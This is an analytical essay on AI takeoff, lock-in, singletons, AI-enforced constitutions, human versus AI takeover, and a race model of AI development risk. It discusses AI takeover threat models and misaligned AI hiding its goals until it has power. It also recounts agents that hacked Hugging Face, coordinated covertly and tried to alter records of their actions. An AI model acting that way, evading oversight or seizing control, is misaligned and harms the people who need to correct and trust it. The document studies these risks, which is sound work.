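Supporters of handing control to AI argue that it could produce better results. Mills reports that they often compare AI to self-driving cars. Once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving will cause deaths they could have prevented. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that was better than any government at preventing wars. Scott Alexander goes further in a passage that Teslo quotes, writing that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

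The alternatives to handing control to AI systems might be worse. An AI that obeys people has to obey particular people, and they could use it to seize power. Mowshowitz does not think a handover is a good solution, but he argues that, apart from not building superintelligence at all, every other plan he knows of is either at least as bad or too unstable to last.

Alexander's condition that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned is hard to meet. People disagree about how to judge a civilisation and have only one to test an AI on, whereas engineers can compare vehicle crashes over millions of journeys, and nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad. A misaligned AI far cleverer than its examiners might also pass any test they could devise. Altman and Brockman add that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding.

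Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. A few thousand people at AI companies can't give it on behalf of eight billion others. A worldwide vote might settle that for people alive today, but it would also bind their descendants. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because we respect their choices for the sake of their freedom, and the sale would end it. A similar argument applies to humanity giving up control permanently. The argument is weaker if the AI would return control whenever people asked, but then they would not really have given it up.

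Many people also want to make their own decisions even when someone else would make better ones. Few former colonies would agree to foreign rule again in return for a more efficient government. A supporter of handover could answer that a benevolent AI would know this and leave people plenty to decide, but the AI would still choose which decisions to leave them.

Many people who expect a handover do not want one. Ball calls their view a "silent consensus", held because they think the outcome is inevitable rather than good. He rejects this view in the Harvard lecture, which he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), but concedes that he could be wrong if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

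How much choice people have will depend partly on takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, a country could hand a few decisions to AI, see how they turned out and take some back. In a fast one, the situation might change several times before a parliament finished debating it. The country would have to let its AI decide or make it wait for human approval, and waiting would be dangerous if a rival's AI could act without it.

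## What would make control permanent

A government, company or AI that came out of a takeoff with power over everyone else would still have to keep it. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A lead in AI could disappear just as quickly once rivals had stolen or rediscovered the leader's methods, unless the leader had already used that lead to build a more durable advantage.

### From a temporary advantage to a singleton

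To become a singleton, whoever wins a decisive strategic advantage must also be able to prevent new threats, including internal ones. In 2003, for example, an American-led force took Baghdad in about three weeks but then faced years of insurgency.

A singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy, a machine or a shared moral code with no ruler. In Bostrom's example of such a code, followers would treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed the code and could spot cheats, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

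Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons was a long trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations. But empires have also broken up, which is largely why the United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding in 1945 to 193 now. Technology could also push either way, since better surveillance would help a central ruler and better encryption would help people hide from one.

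### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is much stronger than ordinary stability because it has to last extremely long. The Kim family's rule of North Korea has been stable since 1948, but few people expect it to continue until the year 5000. Lock-in is also stronger than ordinary path dependence, where an early choice shapes later ones because changing course is costly. More than half of the world's railway track uses the gauge that George Stephenson chose for his early English lines, but any country willing to pay could switch to another gauge.

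In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. By this definition, a locked-in society can still change a great deal. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, that country's system of government might later become unrecognisable, but the long-run outcome might still depend on which country had won.

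In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill finds the word "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that nobody can get out. A dictator who could abolish the regime tomorrow, but never wants to, would have the same effect as one who had no choice. MacAskill prefers to talk about effects that could easily have been different, last for a large part of civilisation's remaining life, and predictably make the future better or worse. He sees no sharp line between these and weaker kinds of path dependence.

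### Why regimes end, and what AI could change

Rulers die, and their successors may have different goals. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as Spain's head of state, and after Franco's death in 1975 the new king helped turn the country into a democracy. A 2005 post on Econlib, an economics website, calls succession the key to how long totalitarian rule can last. If a totalitarian state shields its future leaders from foreign ideas, it may fall behind its rivals, but if it exposes them to those ideas, they may stop believing in the system. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals.

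AI might remove a ruler's need for a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Nobody can upload a mind today, but an AI that imitates a particular ruler's decisions seems much closer. The ruler would still have to trust the imitation.

Subjects can also rebel against a dictatorship. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, the East German security forces did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Robot police might have obeyed an order to shoot. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship might not need much policing, because most of its inhabitants would probably be AI systems it had designed to support it.

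Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Even without a world government, conquest could stop if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. In the past, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that this pattern could end at "technological maturity", when people and AI have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Nobody knows how far away that point is.

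Finally, people lose faith in the systems they run, as many Soviet officials had by the late 1980s. Children rarely inherit their parents' values exactly, but developers could choose an AI's values, and future technology might let people make their own permanent. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who makes himself incapable of doubt.

Past upheaval is a weaker argument against lock-in than it seems, because history could still settle into a lasting state. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. But people design roulette wheels so that the ball will settle, and it is an open question whether history has any stable states.

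### An AI-enforced constitution

Constitutions and scriptures can last for centuries because people can copy them exactly, but each generation has to find new judges and priests to interpret them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that AI would let a regime copy its officials as well. The regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replace its workforce with fresh copies.

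Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that this could work. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve even very complex goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals. If most of the world's economic and military power stood behind such an institution, they think it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. As MacAskill retells the argument, a dominant power would do the following:

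1. Train an AGI that understands a chosen constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Make all military and police AI obey the constitution and look out for attempts to build AI that doesn't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goals after years of learning.

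The storage step is the easiest to believe. Suppose a regime keeps three copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage in any year, and repairs them every year by majority vote. The vote fails only if at least two copies are damaged in the same year, which would happen about once in 330,000 years. With nine copies, at least five would have to be damaged in the same year, which would happen about once in eight trillion years. The calculation assumes that each accident affects only one copy, so it doesn't cover a saboteur who changes all nine.

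The plan also requires its designers to have solved the alignment problem. If they got the AGI's goal slightly wrong, perfect copying would preserve the mistake. The argument is about whether the plan would be possible, not how likely anyone would be to carry it out.

Few people have studied these questions in depth. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this century could be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He could cite only informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

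### The arithmetic of permanence

A low risk of collapse is not enough to make a regime permanent. If a regime has a 10% chance of collapsing in each century, its chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Reducing the risk to 0.1% a century raises that to 99%. But even the safer regime has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

Control would have an even chance of lasting a billion years if the risk of losing it stayed constant at about one in 14 million per century. The risk could start higher if it then kept falling fast enough.

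| Risk of collapse | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every century | 35% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% every century | 99% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the century) | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| 10%, then half as much each century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A regime's chance of lasting forever depends on how fast its risk of collapse falls. If the risk is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on (10% divided by the number of the century), the risks add up without limit, and the chance of survival shrinks slowly towards zero. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each century, the risks add up to only 20%, and the regime has about an 81% chance of never collapsing.

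A world government might at first be able to secure its power for only ten years. If it used those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, it would have reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

To keep power permanently, a government has to make each period of power safer than the one before, as well as longer. Suppose each period in MacAskill's example has a 5% chance of ending in collapse. The government then has a 60% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which cover about 10,000 years, but only a 25% chance of surviving the first 27, which cover more than a billion.

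Some risks might fall this quickly. New inventions would stop destabilising the regime if there were nothing left to invent, and better forecasting would prevent some mistakes. Other risks, such as competition from aliens, have no obvious reason to fall. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expects any civilisation that dominates the Earth to face such competition in roughly a billion years.

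### Would the goals really stay the same?

Hanson made the point about aliens in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His main objection is that living forever does not stop values from changing. Cities, firms, clubs and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots".

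Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* describes how large systems become rigid. Programmers can reorganise a large old software system to make it more flexible for a while, but they nearly always end up replacing it with a new one. Laws also become more tangled and harder to change, though a ruler can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms are no more likely to die than younger ones, but they tend to grow more slowly. If a world government became rigid, there would be no competitor to replace it.

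The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. An old program stops being useful because the computers, users and other programs around it change while its own code stays the same. A ruling AI would have less to adapt to in a world that had run out of new inventions. A rigid regime might also be less efficient and still last just as long.

Hanson later worried about the opposite problem, a world government that works well but has bad values. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had missed this possibility, the most worrying one. He had been considering futarchy, his proposal for using betting markets to choose the policies that best serve agreed goals. A government that became very good at pursuing its goals this way would be dangerous if the goals were bad.

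Even a perfectly preserved goal has to apply to situations its authors never imagined. MacAskill answers that the regime could ask the original AGI. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. But in 1791, less than four years after they helped write it, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. In 1816 Madison, as president, signed a law creating one.

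A single stored AGI would have no co-author to disagree with. But to answer a question about a new technology, it would first have to learn about the technology, and what it learned might change how it understood its goals. The regime could erase the AGI's memory and restore the original after each answer. That would prevent gradual drift, but small differences in how officials explained each new situation could still affect the answers. These problems cast doubt on whether the founders would get the future they wanted, but they are less of a reason to think that the AGI would lose power.

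### Factions and distance

A regime could split from within, even if copies of one person ran it. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, and if copies of him each wanted to be in charge, they would be rivals despite having the same personality. Copies of an AI whose goal was to enforce a particular constitution would have less to fight about, because any of them could achieve that goal for all the others.

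AIs that started with the same goals might still come to disagree after years of different work. An AI that ran the courts and one that ran the army would learn from different experiences, and each might conclude that the other had drifted from the original goals. Regular checks against the stored original would help, but whoever did the checking could decide who stayed in power, and a technician who could alter the original might be the regime's most dangerous opponent.

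Distance would make central control even harder. A message to the nearest other star takes more than four years, so a ruler on Earth would wait over eight for a reply. For a colony on the far side of the galaxy, the wait would be well over 100,000 years. No ruler could direct the response to a rebellion with delays that long. Each colony would need its own AI to enforce the rules, and the ruler would have to trust those AIs to stay loyal without supervision.

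That is a strong objection to a single government of the galaxy, but not to lock-in. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that their first owners could keep them forever. The powers that settled space would then determine who owned what for the rest of history, even if none of them could give orders to the others. He lists several ways to choose the first owners, including letting groups keep whatever they reach first, which would favour the most powerful, and auctioning the systems, which would favour the richest.

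### Rulers who keep their options open

Some people give up absolute power. The Roman general Sulla made himself dictator, rewrote the constitution and then retired, and his successors soon undid much of his work. A world dictator could likewise decide to hold elections, or spend a century thinking before making any permanent choice.

MacAskill accepts this but doesn't find it very reassuring. People often improve their moral views because others argue with them, and a dictator never has to listen to opponents. He also thinks people who seize power are more likely than average to be narcissistic or sadistic. Even a well-meaning ruler might think it reckless to leave the future open, because fascists could take over later.

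Keeping options open also takes power. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill hoped for a "long reflection", a safe period in which humanity could work out what it valued before doing anything irreversible. He acknowledged the paradox that people might have to lock in some institutions to stop others from locking in something worse. Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could become the permanent ruler MacAskill feared.

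In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests a more modest approach. The country leading in AI could pause development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders decided they needed longer. It could also invite every country to a month-long convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI. If the delegates were not ready, they could adopt a temporary one-year constitution. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for one of the best possible futures, whatever that turns out to be.

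Jacob Watts, a reader, replied that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the last, also looks like gradual lock-in. Another reader expected people who favour fast AI progress to oppose even a one-month pause because its supporters hoped to extend it. Temporary measures are safer than permanent ones only if someone can still end them when they expire, and a government that had automated the army in its first year might not let anyone try.

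### Lock-in by agreement

Two powers of similar strength might prefer sharing the future to fighting over it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. If they agreed to share equally, each would get 5,000.

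How good the deal is depends on how much each country values extra resources. If a country values going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 100 to 1,000, then the gamble, which yields 1 unit at worst and 10,000 at best, is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Sharing equally would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

But a country that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at about 5,000 units and gain nothing from the deal. So Bostrom's argument that an AI might value resources this way is also a reason to doubt that it would share them.

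The best time to agree is before anyone knows who is ahead, although that is also when people know least about what they are giving away. In the example above, both countries prefer an equal split only while each has between an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. A country with a 95% chance would want at least 6,300 units.

No court can make a superpower keep a treaty, and a country that could gain nearly everything by cheating would not worry much about sanctions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using AI to make treaties binding. Two countries could build their automated armies so that neither army would break the treaty, and let each other verify this. They could also hand enforcement to a "treaty bot" that neither controlled. Such a treaty could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

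Forethought also considers a jointly built, AI-run army strong enough to deter either country from cheating. If nobody could overpower that army, it would be close to a singleton, even though neither country had conquered the other. A less drastic option is for both countries to grow at the same rate and punish small violations early, as in Cold War arms control. That works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single act of cheating is decisive. A secret invention could break both conditions.

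Even a narrower agreement would be difficult today. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would limit the size of AI training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that AI advances could make it less effective. They also think the political will for it does not exist. A permanent division of the future would also require inspectors to understand the goals of the other side's AI, which is much harder than counting chips.

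People might also make a bad bargain. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the country's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests letting people sign away only a limited share of their future resources, perhaps 10%, and allowing later courts or AI systems to cancel deals that were clearly unwise at the time.

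Countries could put an expiry date on their agreement instead. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a country that had become much stronger by the time an AI treaty expired could demand better terms. If both sides expected that, they might start racing again before the treaty ran out.

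## How takeoff scenarios bear on existential risk

A takeoff could leave someone in permanent control or cause an existential catastrophe, and either could happen without the other. The outcome depends on how fast the takeoff is, how many projects are near the front, and what the winner wants.

### When lasting control would be a catastrophe

Someone's control would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently deprived humanity of most of its potential. A murderous dictatorship that collapsed after forty years would not count if humanity recovered. But a permanent ruler who gave everyone a long and comfortable life could cause an existential catastrophe by reserving 95% of the resources humanity could ever reach for monuments to himself. Everyone might be better off than people are today, but humanity would still have lost most of its potential.

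A misaligned AI is the clearest case of existential risk. If it kills everyone, or keeps a few people alive and uses all other resources for a goal that nobody would care about, the loss is total or nearly total. The only real doubt is whether it would be an existential catastrophe if an AI seized control from people and then built something worthwhile.

Under a dictator, "aligned" AI may be aligned only with the dictator. The outcome then depends on one person's values and on whether anyone can change course later. If the dictator held free elections ten years after seizing control of the world, the seizure would still have been an enormous crime, but not an existential catastrophe.

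Even a broad democratic coalition, which most people would probably prefer, could go wrong. If the most democratic countries of 1850 had fixed their values forever, the United States might still have slavery and no country would let women vote in national elections. A coalition today could be making mistakes that are just as hard for its members to see, perhaps about animals or conscious machines, but it would cause a catastrophe only if it made those mistakes permanent.

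With a balance among several powers, the future doesn't depend on one ruler's character, but the balance could still end in a war that nobody survives, or consist of several permanent dictatorships. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, doubt that a balance among superhuman AI systems would last. An AI can run copies of itself on all the hardware it controls, so they expect small differences in intelligence to grow until one system dominates. This outcome is plausible if each system keeps its improvements secret, but much less so if rivals copy them within months, as they do now.

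### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by a human would be worse than one by AI (*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Forethought, 2025). Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it far more closely than anyone can watch a child. He also thinks today's models are more patient and honest than most people.

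The relevant comparison is between the people and the AI systems that would seize power, because most people and most AI systems never would. Suppose we score values from bad to good, that people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, because we know less about how they will turn out. If only those scoring below 40 seize power, the people who do so average about 35 and the AI systems about 22, even though AI systems score higher overall.

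Davidson raises this problem himself, but thinks it overstates the case against AI, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect rules and other people's freedom, and less on what they would do with the world. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good goals.

A human usurper might also be vengeful or sadistic, and a sadist with permanent power could create something worse than an empty universe. An AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to be cruel. But a human ruler who already has everything has less to gain from mistreating people.

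Davidson is optimistic about AI largely because of how current models behave, but he admits that future training may produce models that behave differently. More of that training will take place in automated environments that reward completing tasks, and less will reward kindness. An AI with a powerful drive to finish projects efficiently might fill the future with projects of no value to anyone. A misaligned AI would also have reason to seem nice until it had power, so pleasant behaviour today is weak evidence of how an AI would behave once it had power.

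A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk often discussed which kind of takeover would be worse, and that several had concluded a human takeover was probably better in expectation. One reason to agree is that a human ruler would probably want some people to survive, and survivors would have at least a chance of regaining control. Nobody has evidence that could settle the comparison.

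### Would a civilisation run by AI be a loss?

An impartial utilitarian could question whether an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Unlike an asteroid that destroyed all complex life, AIs that replaced humanity might settle the galaxy, and if they were conscious or had preferences that mattered, their lives would count as much as ours. Human generations already die and give way to others with somewhat different values. On this view, killing everyone would still be an atrocity, but the future might keep most of its value.

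The definition of an existential catastrophe leaves open whether AI successors could fulfil humanity's potential. A thought experiment suggests that most people care about something more than the survival of the species. In one future, everyone alive enjoys a hundred good years and dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers horribly for two years and dies, and a new population of humans takes over. Many people would choose the first future.

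That choice shows that people care about their own lives, but gives no reason to think that an AI civilisation would be valuable. Such a civilisation might contain no experience, and philosophers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Even conscious AI systems might care about things that seem pointless to us. Parents and children share genes, a culture and a way of growing up, which keeps values from changing completely between generations, but we would have no comparable ties to an AI that had killed us.

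The dissenter can answer that AI systems learn from human writing and human feedback, so they would not be strangers, and that an AI civilisation might turn out better than ours as well as worse. But an AI that took over would have been willing to override everyone else's wishes, which is some evidence that it would treat whoever came next badly. The dissenter's argument is a good reason to doubt that all the value would be lost, but it does little to justify risking a takeover, especially when people could choose to create AI successors later.

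### What makes a fast takeoff dangerous

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would increase the risks from advanced AI in three ways.

Society might be unable to keep up with AI-assisted attacks, particularly biological ones. Where attack and defence are both digital, AI could speed up both, so the balance between them might hold. AI could also help to design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days.

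Oversight might also weaken as people do less of the research, because they would have fewer chances to notice faults and would eventually lose the expertise to understand them. A misaligned AI could then tamper with the training of its successors. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were supposed to work alone, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of what they had done. During an intelligence explosion, the next generation of agents might be at work before anyone had finished reading the previous generation's records.

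Checks on power might fail. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain only people who cannot vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre them. For instance, a group with secret access to a much better AI system could use it to persuade the officials meant to supervise the group, long before the group had an army of robots.

Several factors could reduce these risks. AI may become superhuman at mathematics and hacking years before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people some warning. It could also speed up safety research, and copying could stop anyone from getting far ahead. But for safety to keep up, AI would have to speed up safety research at least as much as everything else. Safety research is also harder, since it is much easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it is hiding something.

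### Is a slow takeoff safer?

A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice and correct problems, but also more time to fight. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario called "Mushroom Cloud Computing" in which China sees the United States pulling ahead, fears it will never catch up, and turns to military threats. The report compares China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when American sanctions helped convince Japanese leaders that war was better than decline. A rivalry lasting decades has many more moments like this than one lasting months.

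A slower takeoff also gives dangerous technology longer to spread. In "Decentralised Mayhem", a scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), progress has been slowing when a company releases a powerful hacking model for anyone to download. Its safeguards hold until a group of researchers removes them, and ransomware then cripples retailers, delivery networks and local governments. The authorities ban further releases, but they can't recall the copies already on thousands of computers.

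That scenario ends in a poorer, more suspicious world, not extinction. Wide access becomes an existential danger mainly if some technology lets a small group kill nearly everyone and nobody can build a defence in time. An engineered pandemic is the usual example. Slow progress also leaves more time for gradual disempowerment.

A slow takeoff can be safer than a fast one in any given year but more dangerous overall, because it lasts longer. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fast takeoff lasts two years with a 10% risk of catastrophe each year, while a slow one lasts thirty years with a 1% risk each year. The fast takeoff has a 19% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the slow one has a 26% chance. Whether the extra time helps depends on what people do with it. If people in the slow takeoff learn from their mistakes and cut the yearly risk by a tenth every year, the total risk falls to about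 9%.

Delaying advanced AI could also lead to more deaths. More than 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 600 million more, equal to 7% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points. It is very generous to assume that AI would cure almost everything almost at once, and anyone who gives much weight to future generations will accept a far longer delay for a far smaller reduction in risk. Growiec and Prettner find that with realistic attitudes to risk, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to build transformative AI at all if the risk of extinction could not be eliminated. Their result reverses only if there is no limit to how good life can get.

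The table classifies scenarios by takeoff speed and number of leading actors. Each cell gives the main danger in that scenario, though any of the dangers could occur in any scenario.

| | One leading actor | Several leading actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | The leader loses control of its AI, or uses it to seize power before anyone can respond | Rivals cut safety to finish first, or attack one another out of fear |
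| **Slow takeoff** | The leader gradually removes every check on its power | Dangerous technology spreads, rivalry leads to war, or competition pushes people out of decisions |

A fast takeoff with one leader has the fewest safeguards, because the outcome may depend on one organisation getting everything right the first time. It also has the fewest competitors pushing that organisation to hurry. A slow takeoff with several leaders offers the most chances to correct mistakes, but rivals may have to agree on the corrections.

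Pavel and colleagues instead sort their eight scenarios by whether one actor or several lead AGI development and by who gains from it. Development could empower the United States, empower its adversaries, weaken both, or stop. They class their AI takeover scenario, "The AGI Coup", as development led by one actor, although it describes companies and armies racing to deploy systems they don't understand. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap, and states struggle against criminals, corporations and political radicals who all have it.

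RAND's researchers chose these scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They judged outcomes by national power rather than existential risk. An American victory that later became a permanent dictatorship would look like a success at first. A treaty that halted AGI would give nobody an advantage but might prevent a catastrophe.

### A model of the race

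Competition plausibly makes developers reckless, but it is less obvious how much the number of competitors matters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

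The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the danger in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

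With maximum enmity and *μ* = 1, two teams each take half of full precautions, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it bears less of the harm from its own recklessness.

Knowing more increases the risk. The next table uses the paper's formulas with maximum enmity and *μ* = 2, a value at which differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

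| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up can win by choosing a level just under 0.2, and with maximum enmity it prefers a nearly 20% chance of success to a rival's victory. The leader must lower its safety level to 0.3 to remove the runner-up's incentive to overtake it. Two teams that know they are closely matched will therefore take hardly any precautions.

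Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

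Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster, unless that risk is already zero. In the five-team case where no team has any information, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggest favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners saves little time.

Nobody has measured enmity or *μ* for real AI companies, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The paper acknowledges that real teams would dislike some rivals more than others and would be unsure of one another's strength. In practice, precautions can also help a company, because customers don't want a product that deletes their files. The model also assumes that the first AI settles everything. If the runner-up could still do well a year later, it would have much less reason to gamble.

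The model also includes only one kind of disaster, so a team that builds a perfectly obedient AI and uses it to rule the world forever counts as a success. In the model, a single team has no competitors, so it takes full precautions and the risk is zero. Anyone who relied on the model alone would therefore always recommend having only one project.

By contrast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between powers more stable. She could be right if uncertainty about who will win causes conflict, but the race model suggests that rivals who know exactly where they stand may take more risks.

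### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their leading AI projects, and tentatively conclude that merging them would do more harm than good.

A merger would end racing between Western companies, but a government could achieve some of the same benefit by regulating separate companies so that none gained by neglecting safety. Competitors also have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and compete for cautious customers. A merged project would lose these incentives, and its teams might still race each other for money and promotion.

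The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could give the West a larger lead, and so more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the technology, or blockade Taiwan. It might also be very hard to pause a project that politicians had sold as the way to beat China.

In the race model, two Western projects and one Chinese one face a 33% chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and the teams have no information about capabilities. Merging the two Western projects reduces that chance to zero if nothing else changes. But if the merger alarms China and enmity doubles, the chance rises to 50%. Reducing the number of teams therefore lowers the risk only if it doesn't make the remaining teams much more hostile.

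A single project could also be either more or less secure. It would have fewer networks to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson think theft would be harder but attempts would be more serious. They expect a single project to help more against theft by terrorists than by the Chinese government, which has the most resources and would be the most determined.

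The deciding factor for them is how much power a single project would have. No competing company would have both the skill and the motive to expose a secret loyalty. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president, leaving fewer independent institutions to object. The government could let other companies adapt and sell the project's models, or restrict the project's right to lobby and buy media companies. But a project that became powerful enough could ignore these policies, while competition would be harder to abolish.

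This argument is strong if several projects would stay independent and roughly equal. If one of them was going to win anyway, the choice would be between a public project with some formal checks and a private one with fewer. Hadshar and Davidson recognise this, and put more effort into improving both arrangements than into choosing between them. Their verdict also depends on how likely misaligned AI is. Someone who thinks racing will probably kill everyone has good reason to accept a greater risk of dictatorship.

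### What international proposals would change

International agreements could reduce the pressure to race without giving one country all the power. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly AI capabilities may increase and requiring developers to show that safety measures work before development continues. If every leading project obeyed the same limits, none could gain by cutting precautions, and the number of projects would matter less. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such rules to slow every company except one it favoured.

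Limits need to be verified, which reveals who is ahead. In the race model, that knowledge is dangerous because the runner-up can respond by taking more risks. An agreement that also enforced safety standards would remove that option. Until such an agreement exists, it may be better for companies to report their progress to regulators and independent auditors than to announce it to their rivals. However, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy makes trust harder to build.

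Chan and colleagues also propose smaller steps that could come first. Countries could share information about accidents, agree on which warning signs to report, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and say in advance whether they would try to stop a rival from automating its research. These steps would not limit anyone's AI, but they could keep a government from mistaking an ordinary advance for an attempt at domination.

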